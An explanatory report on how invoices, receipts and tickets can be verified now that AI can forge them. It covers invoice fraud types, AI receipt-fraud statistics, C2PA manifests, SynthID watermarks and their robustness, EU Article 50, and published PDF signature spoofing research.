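# Provenance signals for tickets, invoices and identity documents when AI can forge them

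## What must a document prove, and what has generative AI changed?

Receipts, invoices, tickets and identity documents let people act on facts they did not witness. An accounts clerk reimburses a dinner she did not attend, and a conductor accepts that a passenger has paid for a seat. For a long time, people trusted these documents partly because they were hard to make. Letterheads, embossed paper and stamps took money or skill, so a document that looked genuine usually was. Generative AI, software that produces text and images from a written request, has removed most of that difficulty, so a document's appearance is now weak evidence that it is genuine.

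Two broad methods can replace inspection by a trained person. Content detection still examines the document itself, but uses software to judge from the pixels, text and layout alone whether it is forged. The other method relies on provenance signals, which are checkable evidence of where the document came from, such as a signature its maker added when creating it, an answer from the maker's own records, or an entry in a shared register.

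Suppose a supplier delivers valves to a factory and emails a PDF invoice for 12,400 euros, payable within sixty days to a bank account printed on the page. The supplier is the issuer, the body named as the document's source. The factory's accounts department is the checker, which must decide whether to accept the document. If the supplier takes the same invoice to a bank and asks for an advance, the supplier is also the holder, the party presenting the document, and the bank is a second checker. A forger is anyone who makes or alters a document so that a checker will accept something false. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, an employee who invents a lunch receipt and claims the money back is both forger and holder.

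"Is it genuine?" is too coarse a question for any checker. It breaks up into six:

1. Origin: did the body named on the document really issue it?
2. Integrity: has anyone altered it since?
3. Uniqueness: is this the only copy in use, or has someone already presented another?
4. Validity: does the issuer still stand behind it, or has it expired or met with a cancellation?
5. Holder binding: is the person presenting it the person to whom the issuer gave it?
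6. Truth: did the event that it records take place?

Any of these can fail while most of the others hold. A stolen passport that the owner has not yet reported is authentic, unaltered, the only copy, still valid and accurate, but the wrong person has it. Which properties matter most also depends on the document. The seller of an unnamed concert ticket cares little about who uses it, but a lot about whether more than one person does. An employer checking a receipt mainly wants to know whether it is true, and cares about its origin only as evidence of that.

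### What cryptography can supply

Cryptography can provide strong evidence of a document's origin and integrity, but only partial evidence of its validity. It starts with a hash function, a public algorithm that turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a very different hash, and the algorithm is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't show who issued the file, because a forger can compute one as easily as the issuer can.

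A digital signature adds a private key, which the issuer keeps secret, and a linked public key, which the issuer publishes. The issuer computes the signature from the document's hash and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key.

In a toy version, the "hash" of the invoice is the sum of the digits in its amount, so 12,400 gives 7. The supplier's private key is 11, and its public key is the pair 3 and 51. To sign, the supplier multiplies eleven 7s together, divides by 51 and keeps the remainder, 31, which it sends with the invoice as the signature. The factory multiplies three 31s together, gets 29,791, divides by 51 and finds a remainder of 7. The digits of the amount also add up to 7, so the signature is valid. If someone has changed the amount to 42,400, the digits add up to 10 and the check fails.

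The toy scheme has two weaknesses that real systems must fix. The digits of 21,400 also add up to 7, so that amount would pass the check, which is why real signatures need a hash like SHA-256. And anyone who notices that 51 is 3 times 17 can work out the private key in a minute. In the widely used RSA-2048 scheme, the number in place of 51 has 617 digits, and the difficulty of splitting it into its two factors protects the key.

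The factory still has to know that the public key belongs to the supplier and not to a forger using the supplier's name. A certificate establishes this with a statement, signed by an authority, that a given key belongs to a named organisation or product. The authority's own key must also be vouched for, and the chain ends at a trust list, which contains the certificates or authorities that the checker's software accepts. Web browsers and PDF readers do not all use the same list, and whoever compiles a list in effect decides whose signatures the software accepts.

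Keys get stolen, companies close and passengers ask for refunds, so the system also needs revocation, which means declaring a key, a certificate or a single document invalid before its expiry date. Revocation works only if checkers consult the list of cancellations. The signature on a cancelled ticket remains mathematically valid, so a checker who relies on it alone will let the passenger through.

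### Five frauds on one invoice

The 12,400-euro invoice can go wrong in at least five ways, and the usual remedy for one of them does nothing against another.

In an invented-supplier fraud, someone, often an employee who can approve payments, bills the factory in the name of a firm that does not exist. The invoice fails on both origin and truth, because there is no such firm and nobody sold any valves. A more careful fraudster registers a real company to send the invoice. The invoice then passes on origin, because the shell company did send it and could even obtain a certificate to sign it, but it still fails on truth. This kind of fraud is common. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.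 Billing schemes, the category that includes shell suppliers, appeared in 21% of them, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median duration of 14 months.

A changed amount is the simplest case. A bookkeeper at the factory changes 12,400 to 42,400 on an invoice, gets the larger payment approved and diverts the difference. The supplier exists and the valves arrived, so the invoice fails only on integrity.

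Changing the bank account on an invoice usually takes an outsider who can read or imitate the supplier's email. The invoice fails on integrity if the outsider edits the real PDF, and on origin if they send a new one under the supplier's name. Everything else on the page may be correct, and the factory tends to learn of the fraud when the real supplier sends a reminder. American police count this as business email compromise, which also covers any other payment request from a hijacked or imitated business mailbox. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, describes a city government office in Oregon that lost over $6 million this way in April 2025. The money was recovered without anyone having to examine the document, because the receiving account was already under suspicion. A month earlier, a home buyer in Missouri had sent more than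 $1.3 million to it because of a false email from a "title company".

Suppliers often sell an invoice to a finance company rather than wait sixty days for payment. The company advances most of the money and collects from the buyer later. A dishonest supplier can sell the same invoice to two lenders. Both copies are authentic and accurate and lack only uniqueness, so neither lender can detect the fraud by examining its own copy.

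An invoice for goods that were never delivered can be genuine in every respect except that what it says is false. The supplier is real, the PDF is unaltered and only one lender holds the invoice, but the valves never left the warehouse. The factory that ordered them can find this out by checking with staff at its own loading bay, which is harder for a lender in another city.

None of the five concerns validity or holder binding. An invoice can become invalid, for instance when the supplier cancels it with a credit note, but these two properties matter most for tickets and identity documents.

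### How much forgery comes from AI

AppZen, a company that sells software for auditing expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025, but by mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8% of the fakes (Gaetano, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, Accounting Today, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports 1,471 AI fakes from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming $148,143 in all. According to TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts*, these totals cover the whole fourteen months. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), cites a Financial Times report that put the AI-generated share of AppZen's flagged fakes at about 14% in September 2025.

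The PYMNTS headline overstates this. The 70.8% is a share of the fakes that one vendor's software caught, so it excludes expense fraud with genuine receipts and any fakes the software missed. If the software got better at detecting AI-generated fakes, the share would rise even if employees behaved exactly as before. AppZen's chief technology officer said in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage" of all the receipts employees submit.

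The sums are also small, averaging about $100 a receipt and two receipts per offender. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and the largest total for one person was about $12,900. AppZen thinks offenders deliberately stay under the limits below which companies approve claims automatically. That is plausible, but older fakes built from templates averaged only $182, and people may now be forging receipts for small purchases such as lunches simply because it takes less effort. The median expense-reimbursement scheme in ACFE's data cost the employer $36,000, so all the fakes AppZen found in fourteen months add up to about four such cases.

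Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 professional workers in the United States and 1,000 in Britain online between 5 and 8 May 2026 for Emburse, which also sells expense software. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports that 40% of the American respondents said they had made a fake receipt with AI: 19% to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate one and 6% to replace a lost receipt. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) puts the figure at 29% for Britain and 34% for the two countries together. It describes the 19% differently, as people who claimed more than they had spent, so the split between inventing and inflating is hard to rely on.

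The 6% are an odd case under the six properties because their receipts had a false origin but recorded a true event. In the survey, 27% of the Americans admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, which can involve the reverse, a real receipt attached to a false claim.

It is hard to reconcile 40% of workers with "an extremely small percentage" of receipts. The survey asked whether people had ever done it, so doing it once was enough for a yes, which may explain part of the gap. Software may also miss most of the fakes, or some people may answer quick online surveys carelessly. Neither company's data is enough to decide between these explanations. Both companies benefit from alarm, and Emburse's chief revenue officer calls AI-powered prevention and detection "the only effective defense". The AppZen trend is better evidence than the survey because it counts documents rather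 than recollections. Even allowing generously for improved detectors, it points to a large shift in how people make fake receipts, but it is poor evidence that there are many more of them.

Independent figures on document fraud do not separate AI forgeries from other kinds. In the cases behind ACFE's 2026 study, 39% of fraudsters had created false physical documents to hide their fraud, 33% had altered physical ones, and 28% had created false electronic ones. Most of the period the study covers precedes the jump in AppZen's data, so it serves as a baseline, one in which document forgery was already common. Examining documents first exposed only 5% of the frauds, compared with 43% for tips.

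In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $30 million of the $3.05 billion lost. These figures are undercounts. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts apply the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, and a victim who paid a well-written false invoice has no way to know what wrote it. Still, total losses from business email compromise rose only about 3% from $2.95 billion in 2023, while text and image generators improved greatly. If AI had transformed this kind of fraud, total losses would probably have risen more by now.

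ACFE, the fraud examiners' association, surveyed its members in October 2025 for its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), produced with the anti-fraud software company SAS. More than half said that AI document forgery had grown over the previous two years, 55% expected it to grow significantly over the next two, and 7% thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud. These figures are opinions, drawn from 713 usable replies to a survey sent to 77,392 people.

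### What is new and what is old

People forged receipts long before generative AI. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) recalls when this took special paper and printers, and a British company advertised its services to people hiding affairs. Once shops moved to computer-printed receipts, a forger needed some skill in layout and image editing. Then came websites with fill-in templates, which Gaetano calls "sketchy", and sites such as OnlyFake that sold pictures of identity documents. By 2024, anyone determined to fake a restaurant receipt could do so for a few dollars.

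With AI, a forger no longer needs determination. A free image generator produces a receipt in under a minute, with no editing skill and no visit to a dubious website. It can also supply new creases, thermal-paper texture and phone-camera blur on each attempt, whereas a template gives every customer the same layout, which a checker may recognise after seeing it twice. The receipts that expense companies showed to the Financial Times even listed items that matched real menus.

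Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, said in November 2025 that he had yet to see an AI receipt "that would genuinely fool me", and recommended looking for missing tax numbers and wear that was too even. A month earlier, an executive at the expense-software firm SAP Concur was telling customers not to trust their eyes. Image generators have improved a good deal since then, so Pay's confidence in visual clues is probably out of date. He was right, though, that the companies in real trouble are those that approve claims without checking them, and that they should have had a proper review in place before AI. In the same ICAEW article, Esther Phillips of the law firm Tenet Law describes a review of this kind, which compares a receipt with the employee's diary and earlier claims.

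On the 12,400-euro invoice, AI helps with some frauds much more than others. It helps most with the invented supplier, because the fraudster can now easily forge more than the invoice. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can supply a "ghost vendor" with a long paper trail. A suspicious clerk would ask to see just that kind of evidence, such as quotations, order confirmations or a polite dispute about a delivery date. Changing the amount or the bank account already took only a few minutes in a PDF editor, and AI saves the forger little beyond some care over fonts and wording. Selling an invoice twice needs no forgery, so AI adds nothing. When goods were never delivered, the invoice itself is also genuine, but a cautious lender will usually also want a signed delivery note and a photograph of the pallets, both of which a generator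 can now make.

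## Do marks placed by AI generators expose forged documents?

Several makers of image generators now mark the images their software produces so that people can later identify them as AI-generated. These marks are attractive to checkers because the document's issuer doesn't have to do anything. A clerk who doubts a lunch receipt, or a lender looking at a photograph of pallets, can upload the file and get an answer in seconds. This catches some forgeries, but a forger has many ways to end up with an unmarked document, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a document is genuine.

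### How the two marks work

The first mark is a signed record inside the image file. These records, publicly called Content Credentials, follow a standard maintained by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a generator finishes an image, it writes a manifest, a short statement recording the tool and the time, adds a hash of the image, and signs the whole with the company's private key. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software then checks the signature, the signer's certificate and the image's hash in turn.

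A matching manifest is strong evidence of where an image came from, but it is easily lost. Saving the image in another format changes its bytes and therefore its hash. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no manifest.

The second mark is a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels. The best-known is Google DeepMind's SynthID. A neural network changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google intends the mark to remain readable after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot.

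Google keeps its detection code private, so the arithmetic is easier to follow in Pixel Seal, an open-source watermark from Meta. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, used it to hide the same string of 256 ones and zeros in each of 500 AI-generated pictures. The detector reads 256 digits from an image and counts how many match the original string. An unmarked image matches about half by chance. The researchers set the threshold at three quarters, or 192 digits, which is eight standard deviations above that, so an unmarked image is very unlikely to reach it by chance. Marked images matched on 99.9% of digits on average. After a simulated screenshot, which shrank and compressed the picture, the lowest match among the 500 was 90.6%.

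The manifest holds more detail than the watermark but is easier to lose. The two work best together when the watermark holds a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. Until August 2026, Google also put a visible mark on its AI images. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that users can now turn it off, while the invisible SynthID mark stays. A clerk can no longer expect a logo in the corner of Google's AI images, though anyone with basic editing skills could already remove one.

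### What OpenAI's checking tool can conclude

OpenAI has attached C2PA manifests to its images since 2024. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), first published on 19 May, it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would also carry SynthID watermarks. It also opened a web page where anyone can upload an image and check for both marks. On 31 July it extended the watermark to audio and began offering checks through an API, so that an expense system can test every incoming receipt automatically. On 5 October it extended its marking to text in the European Union.

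Google opened its own detector to everyone two days later. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) says it covers content from Google's tools and those of its partners. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the partners. When the detector launched, however, coverage of Apple's models was still due "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

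If OpenAI's tool finds one of the company's marks, it reports that the image came from OpenAI's software. If it finds none, it draws no conclusion. OpenAI explains on its help page that the image may be older than the marks or come from a product that does not add them. A website may also have stripped the manifest on upload, or compression or editing may have damaged the watermark. The tool looks only for OpenAI's own marks, so a fake from another company's generator gives the same result as a photograph of a real receipt. According to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the tool can't yet check video.

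Finding a mark also supports only a narrow conclusion. According to the help page, a mark does not prove that the content is accurate or unedited, and it does not identify who made the image or why.

An example with invented numbers shows why the tool should treat a blank result as inconclusive. Suppose a company receives 10,000 receipts, of which 100, or 1%, are forged. Forgers made 70 of the 100 with generators that add marks, and half of those marks survive until the receipt is checked. No genuine receipt carries a mark. The tool then catches 35 forgeries and finds nothing on the other 65 or on the 9,900 genuine receipts. A receipt with no detected mark therefore has a 65 in 9,965 chance of being forged, or about 0.65%, which is only about a third lower than the original 1%.

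A tougher watermark would have limited benefit because some generators don't add one. Even if every mark survived, 30 forgeries would still pass, and the chance that an unmarked document was forged would be 30 in 9,930, or about 0.3%. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. The share of AI images with a mark is probably well above 38%, because the survey predates OpenAI's adoption of SynthID and counts generators rather than images, and a few large services make a great many of the images. Google said in spring 2026 that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with its tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026).

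Forgers do not pick generators at random, though. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can decide whether it adds a mark, and a forger who learns that the checker looks for marks has a reason to switch. The small-time offenders in AppZen's data may never bother to switch, and many probably use whichever chatbot is already on their phone. Catching a third of such forgeries is well worth the price of an API call, but the checker may then examine unmarked documents less carefully. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that marks and detectors may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in whatever passes.

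### Why documents are a hard case

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, explains that digital pictures are full of noise the eye ignores, which an encoder can freely alter to hide a watermark. A page of black type on white paper has very little of this noise. Young and colleagues note that robust techniques are lacking for binary images, in which every pixel is either black or white. Many office scanners produce binary images, and a clean PDF invoice is similar.

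AI generators' marks are more useful on a fake restaurant receipt, provided the forger asked for a photograph with creases and a tabletop in the background, and more useful still on the lender's picture of pallets. The marks may therefore help more with the evidence supporting the 12,400-euro valve invoice than with the invoice itself.

A forger can also make an invoice without generating an image, by asking a chatbot for the wording and pasting it into an ordinary template. That leaves only a text watermark to find, and text watermarks work poorly on documents. Young and colleagues say that paraphrasing defeats every current method and that accuracy drops on short passages. Goedecke attributes the weakness to text having almost no room for a hidden signal, because a reader notices nearly any change. An invoice has even less room than an essay, because the supplier's name, the date, the account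 number and the amount each have one correct form that a generator can't vary.

Text marking is also new and patchy. The Ukrainian news report *Google тепер дозволить користувачам видаляти видимі водяні знаки* (Сизов, 2026) mentions Anthropic's much-debated decision in August to watermark the text and files that its Claude models produce. *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports finding a promise of text watermarks for the Gemini app and website but not for the API, which an invoice-writing program would normally use.

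Marks can also miss small alterations. When Google Photos began marking AI edits, Google (2025) warned that some, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, would be too small for SynthID to label. Changing 12,400 to 42,400 alters one character, so it might also go unlabelled. If a bookkeeper makes the change in a PDF editor without using AI, no AI generator is involved to add a mark.

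### How well SynthID survives attack

The clearest success so far came in the summer of 2026, when a fake image of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. The fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the watermark had survived screenshots and sharing between platforms. Receipts are handled similarly when an employee photographs a screen or an expense app compresses an upload, but they have less texture to protect the mark.

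None of those people were trying to remove the watermark. Deliberate attempts have had mixed results. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (May 2026) tested six removal attacks from four families on AI-generated images. One attack removed the watermark from 2 of 186 images (1.1%), while another from the same family removed it from 334 of 500 (66.8%). Removal also left traces that a trained detector could find. Each detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on, so a new attack might well go unnoticed.

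*MarkNull* (August 2026) is the newest academic test of SynthID itself. On 20 images made with Google's own generator, SynthID held up against one class of attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that a capable attacker can sometimes defeat the mark. The researchers had no access to Google's detector code, so they asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each mark was still present.

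Gemini has not always checked files for watermarks reliably. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) used it to test a doctored photograph that the White House had posted and got contradictory answers across three tests. In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Gemini tended to repeat its result for the first file in a chat when users uploaded others. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes both false alarms and missed marks, and Google said on 16 July that it had resolved the problem. A clerk who checked twenty receipts in one conversation that month could have accepted or rejected all of them based on the result for the first. These chatbot errors are separate from any weakness in the watermark, and a dedicated detector or an API ought to avoid most of them.

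In April 2026, a software developer announced that he had reverse-engineered SynthID and could both strip the mark from images and add it to others. Google denied this, and AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked?* quotes the company as saying it is "incorrect" to say the tool can systematically remove SynthID. In The Verge, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026) concluded "Kind of, but not really", without running its own test. Google's use of "systematically" does not rule out the tool working some of the time, which would fit the August result. In July, Ars Technica still called the watermark "hard to break". That is a fair description for ordinary expense fraud, since few people who fake a receipt will attack a watermark first, but a gang selling forged identity documents has more reason to try.

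Public detectors help forgers as well as clerks, because a forger can check a document before submitting it. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public.

### When a genuine document carries an AI mark

A detector's finding that an image carries an AI mark can be disputed. In October 2026 the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool, which suggests that it was at least partly at fault. Young and colleagues point out that phone software can retouch a picture with AI without its owner noticing, so in some disputes the detector and the person who posted the image may both be right.

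The same thing could happen to an honest employee who used an AI tool to sharpen a photograph of a faded receipt. If 1% of the genuine receipts in the hypothetical batch of 10,000, or 99 receipts, carry a mark for reasons like this, the detector flags 134 receipts, of which only 35 are forged. A flagged receipt is still 26 times as likely to be forged as an average one, so it is worth asking the employee about it, but an automatic rejection would be wrong about three times in four.

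Someone can also exploit the effect on purpose. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, because it makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In one of their scenarios, an attacker has an AI tool make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified the image, and a crude detector then labels the whole picture as AI-made. A customer who does not want to pay for the valves could circulate a copy of the real invoice that carries such a mark and say that the supplier's claim is fake. Young and colleagues propose that checking tools show which part of the image was edited, with a small picture of the original when one exists. A factory clerk could then see that only a corner of the background had changed, which a plain watermark result would not show.

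The two marks can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues took their 500 watermarked AI pictures and attached a validly signed manifest that mentioned only editing by a person and left out the AI origin, an omission the C2PA specification permits. Every picture then passed the signature check, even though its pixels still carried a clear AI watermark. The official Content Credentials checking site, which does not look for watermarks, displayed the picture they submitted as human-edited and warned only that it did not recognise the researchers' certificate.

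The researchers ran both checks and compared the results. This sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed, cropped and screenshot versions. The test was easy, because the researchers controlled both the marking and the detection, used one strong watermark, and worked with pictures made from general prompts rather than receipts or scans. The principle still applies to documents. If a file's signed record mentions only a PDF editor but its pixels contain a SynthID watermark, the checker should ask for an explanation.

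Young and colleagues worked out every result a checker could get by using a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. A fingerprint is a hash designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly, which the company keeps in a database to match against later copies. They assumed that the company had created and signed the image on secure servers and linked all three records. Of the 60 possible combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the manifest is present and matches the image, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches it.

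Both situations require the image data to be exactly what the generator signed. A screenshot of an AI-generated receipt can never meet that condition, even if its watermark survives. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that investigators have access to the rest. An accounts clerk should have the same access as investigators, because she does not need to be certain of the image's whole history before asking an employee for the matching card payment.

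### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form from August 2026, so that others can detect it as AI-made. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google signed the accompanying code of practice in July. OpenAI cites its commitments under the same code as its reason for wanting to mark every kind of output, and its text marking reached the EU in October.

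The duty applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, allowing for the limits of each type of content. That allowance may matter a good deal for black-and-white pages and short strings of text, where marking works worst. The duty also falls on the companies that provide AI systems, and forgers can choose a tool whose maker ignores it. California and China have tried to close this gap. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that leave out lasting marks, according to Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026. China already prohibits people from deleting or hiding AI labels, though this presumably would not deter someone forging an invoice.

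Even with perfect compliance, the marks required by Article 50 would show only that an AI tool made an invoice. The factory's accounts department needs to know whether its supplier issued the invoice and whether the bank account is right. A supplier may well have ChatGPT draw up its invoices as images, and each would carry a mark and still be payable. A fraudster who changes the bank details in an old PDF editor produces an invoice with no mark, on which the factory owes nothing. A detector for AI marks would flag only the supplier's invoice.

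## What does signing a file prove, and where does it fail?

An AI generator's mark can show which tool made an image, but to find out whether the supplier issued the 12,400-euro invoice, the factory needs evidence that only the supplier could have added, such as a digital signature. The supplier can sign the PDF itself, which the format has allowed since 2000, or attach a signed C2PA record like those that image generators use. The mathematics behind both methods is sound. Most failures have come from the software that checks the signatures and from people assuming a valid signature proves more than it does.

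### Signing and checking a PDF invoice

Suppose the finished invoice is a 90,000-byte file. The supplier's signing software reserves a gap, say from byte 70,000 to byte 80,000, and hashes everything outside it. The software signs the hash with the supplier's private key and writes the signature into the gap, along with the supplier's certificate. It should then send a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the two together. Finally, the software writes the resulting timestamp into the gap.

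When the factory opens the file, its PDF viewer hashes the 80,000 bytes outside the signature and checks the signature against that hash. If a bookkeeper has changed 12,400 to 42,400, the check fails. If the check succeeds, the viewer traces the signer's certificate back to an authority on its trust list and checks whether the certificate has been revoked.

Adobe's viewer accepts certificate authorities on Adobe's own list and on a list that the European Union maintains. C2PA (2025) cites both lists as evidence that this approach works. A supplier or a forger can also make their own certificate in a few minutes. A signature made with it will pass the mathematical check, but the viewer should warn that it cannot confirm who the signer is. A clerk who knows only that a file has a signature therefore can't tell where it came from.

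The timestamp matters because certificates often expire within three years, while an auditor may check an invoice much later. Suppose the supplier signs in March 2027 with a certificate that expires in June, and the auditor opens the file in 2030. The timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether the supplier signed in March or a thief signed last week with the supplier's old key. European standards define several levels of this protection. As C2PA explains, one level adds the timestamp, a higher one also stores evidence of the certificate's status, and an archive can add fresh timestamps over the years.

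### Seals that identify an organisation

A personal signature suits a contract better than an invoice, because the clerk who signs an invoice may leave the company next month, and it doesn't matter which clerk signed. The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 therefore provides for an electronic seal, which software can apply to thousands of invoices overnight. Technically the seal works like a signature, but its certificate identifies a legal person, such as a company or a public body, instead of an individual.

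The strongest kind of seal under the regulation is the qualified seal. To use one, an organisation must get its certificate from a supervised provider and keep the key in a certified device. The law then presumes that the data are intact and the stated origin is correct, so a customer who disputes the origin of a sealed invoice has to provide evidence that it is wrong.

A seal is most useful against fraud in which an outsider changes the bank account on an invoice. Someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox but does not control its sealing key cannot seal a new invoice in the supplier's name, or change the account number on a sealed one without breaking the seal. They can still register a company with a nearly identical name and buy a genuine seal for it. The certificate will contain the wrong company's details, but the clerk will notice only if she or her software compares them with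 the supplier's record. The outsider can also send an invoice with no seal, which may well work because EU law no longer requires suppliers to sign electronic invoices.

### How researchers spoofed signed PDFs

In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum published *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, named after a signed Amazon document they had altered to promise them that sum. They exploited the way PDF viewers determine which bytes to hash and which to display, without breaking any cryptography.

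Sometimes the researchers only had to damage the signature's own data, for instance by deleting the entry that lists the hashed bytes. Some viewers could not run the check and showed the signature as valid anyway. The researchers also added new page content at the end of the file. PDF allows additions after signing, partly so that a second person can sign, and a viewer is supposed to warn when they change what the page shows. Malformed additions did not trigger the warning. Finally, the researchers moved some of the signed bytes elsewhere in the file and put new content in their place, so that the viewer hashed the old content and displayed the new.

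At least one of these attacks worked on 21 of the 22 desktop viewers the researchers tested, and on six of eight online checking services. The researchers told the makers before publishing, and the makers issued fixes. According to the paper, a likely cause was that there was no standard procedure for verifying a PDF signature, so every maker had devised its own.

Members of the same group got past those fixes with *Shadow Attacks* in 2021. This time, the attacker hides extra content in the PDF before anyone signs it. Suppose a bookkeeper at the factory draws up a payment approval that shows 12,400 euros, with 42,400 concealed underneath. After the manager signs it, the bookkeeper appends a small change, of a type that PDF allows after signing, which reveals the hidden figure while the signature still appears valid. This worked on 16 of 29 viewers, including Adobe Acrobat. Adobe had released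 a fix in May 2020, but some other affected viewers were still unpatched when the paper appeared.

A factory that keeps a mainstream viewer up to date should be safe from the published attacks. The attacks in *Shadow Attacks* also pose little danger to an invoice that the supplier both writes and seals, because the attacker needs access to the file before the supplier seals it. They are more dangerous for documents that one person drafts and another signs, such as contracts and internal approvals.

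### How C2PA signs a file

In version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification (2026), a manifest contains assertions, a claim and a claim signature. An assertion is a single statement about the file, such as which program created it or that someone cropped it. The claim lists the assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature over that list. C2PA requires every manifest to include at least an assertion about the actions performed and a "hard binding", which is a hash of the file's bytes.

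The manifest usually sits inside the file it describes, so the hash has to skip the manifest's bytes, just as a PDF signature skips its gap. The specification calls the skipped bytes an exclusion range. When someone later edits the file with software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". A checker can then see a history of the file, which an ordinary PDF signature does not offer.

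The C2PA specification covers documents as well as pictures. It lists PDF 1.7 and 2.0 among its formats and has separate appendices on PDFs and on files built as ZIP archives. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives, and version 1.4 added support for them in November 2023, according to a mailing-list post by Adobe's Rosenthol. The manifest is stored as an extra entry in the archive, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa-zip 0.2.0*, the manual for a programming library. The specification also includes examples of how to record that someone removed pages from a PDF or restyled a range of cells in Excel.

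Software support has been slower. An old release of C2PA's command-line tool, documented in Docs.rs' *c2patool*, could read manifests in PDFs but not write them. By July 2026, C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) described the standard as covering PDFs and common Office formats, and commercial signing services accept documents too.

A supplier can use both a C2PA manifest and a PDF signature on one invoice, provided the signature comes last. C2PA's *Content Authenticity for PDF* (2021) explains that adding the manifest afterwards would change the bytes that the signature covers. The software therefore has to decide the size and position of the gap for the signature in advance and list that gap among the manifest's exclusion ranges.

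Any programmer can write software that produces manifests, so C2PA needs a way to identify signers that deserve trust. In June 2025 it launched a conformance programme for products that create manifests, products that check them (validators) and authorities that issue the certificates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. A validator reports a manifest as "Valid" if the manifest is intact and "Trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to C2PA's trust list.

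### Whose name is in a C2PA certificate?

A C2PA certificate identifies the application or service that produced the signature, not the author of the document, according to *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026). Shanley works for DigiCert, which sells these certificates. The C2PA specification likewise describes the trust list as covering authorities that certify "hardware & software signers". An accounts clerk who sees the word "Trusted" on an invoice will probably assume that the supplier has been checked, and in most cases she would be wrong.

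A forger can therefore open a conforming program, type the supplier's name and a new bank account into an invoice template, and export a file whose manifest a validator will report as Trusted. The cryptography works correctly, and the manifest accurately records which program created the file and when, but it doesn't show whether the supplier issued the invoice. The clerk could check that if the invoice were a PDF sealed by the supplier.

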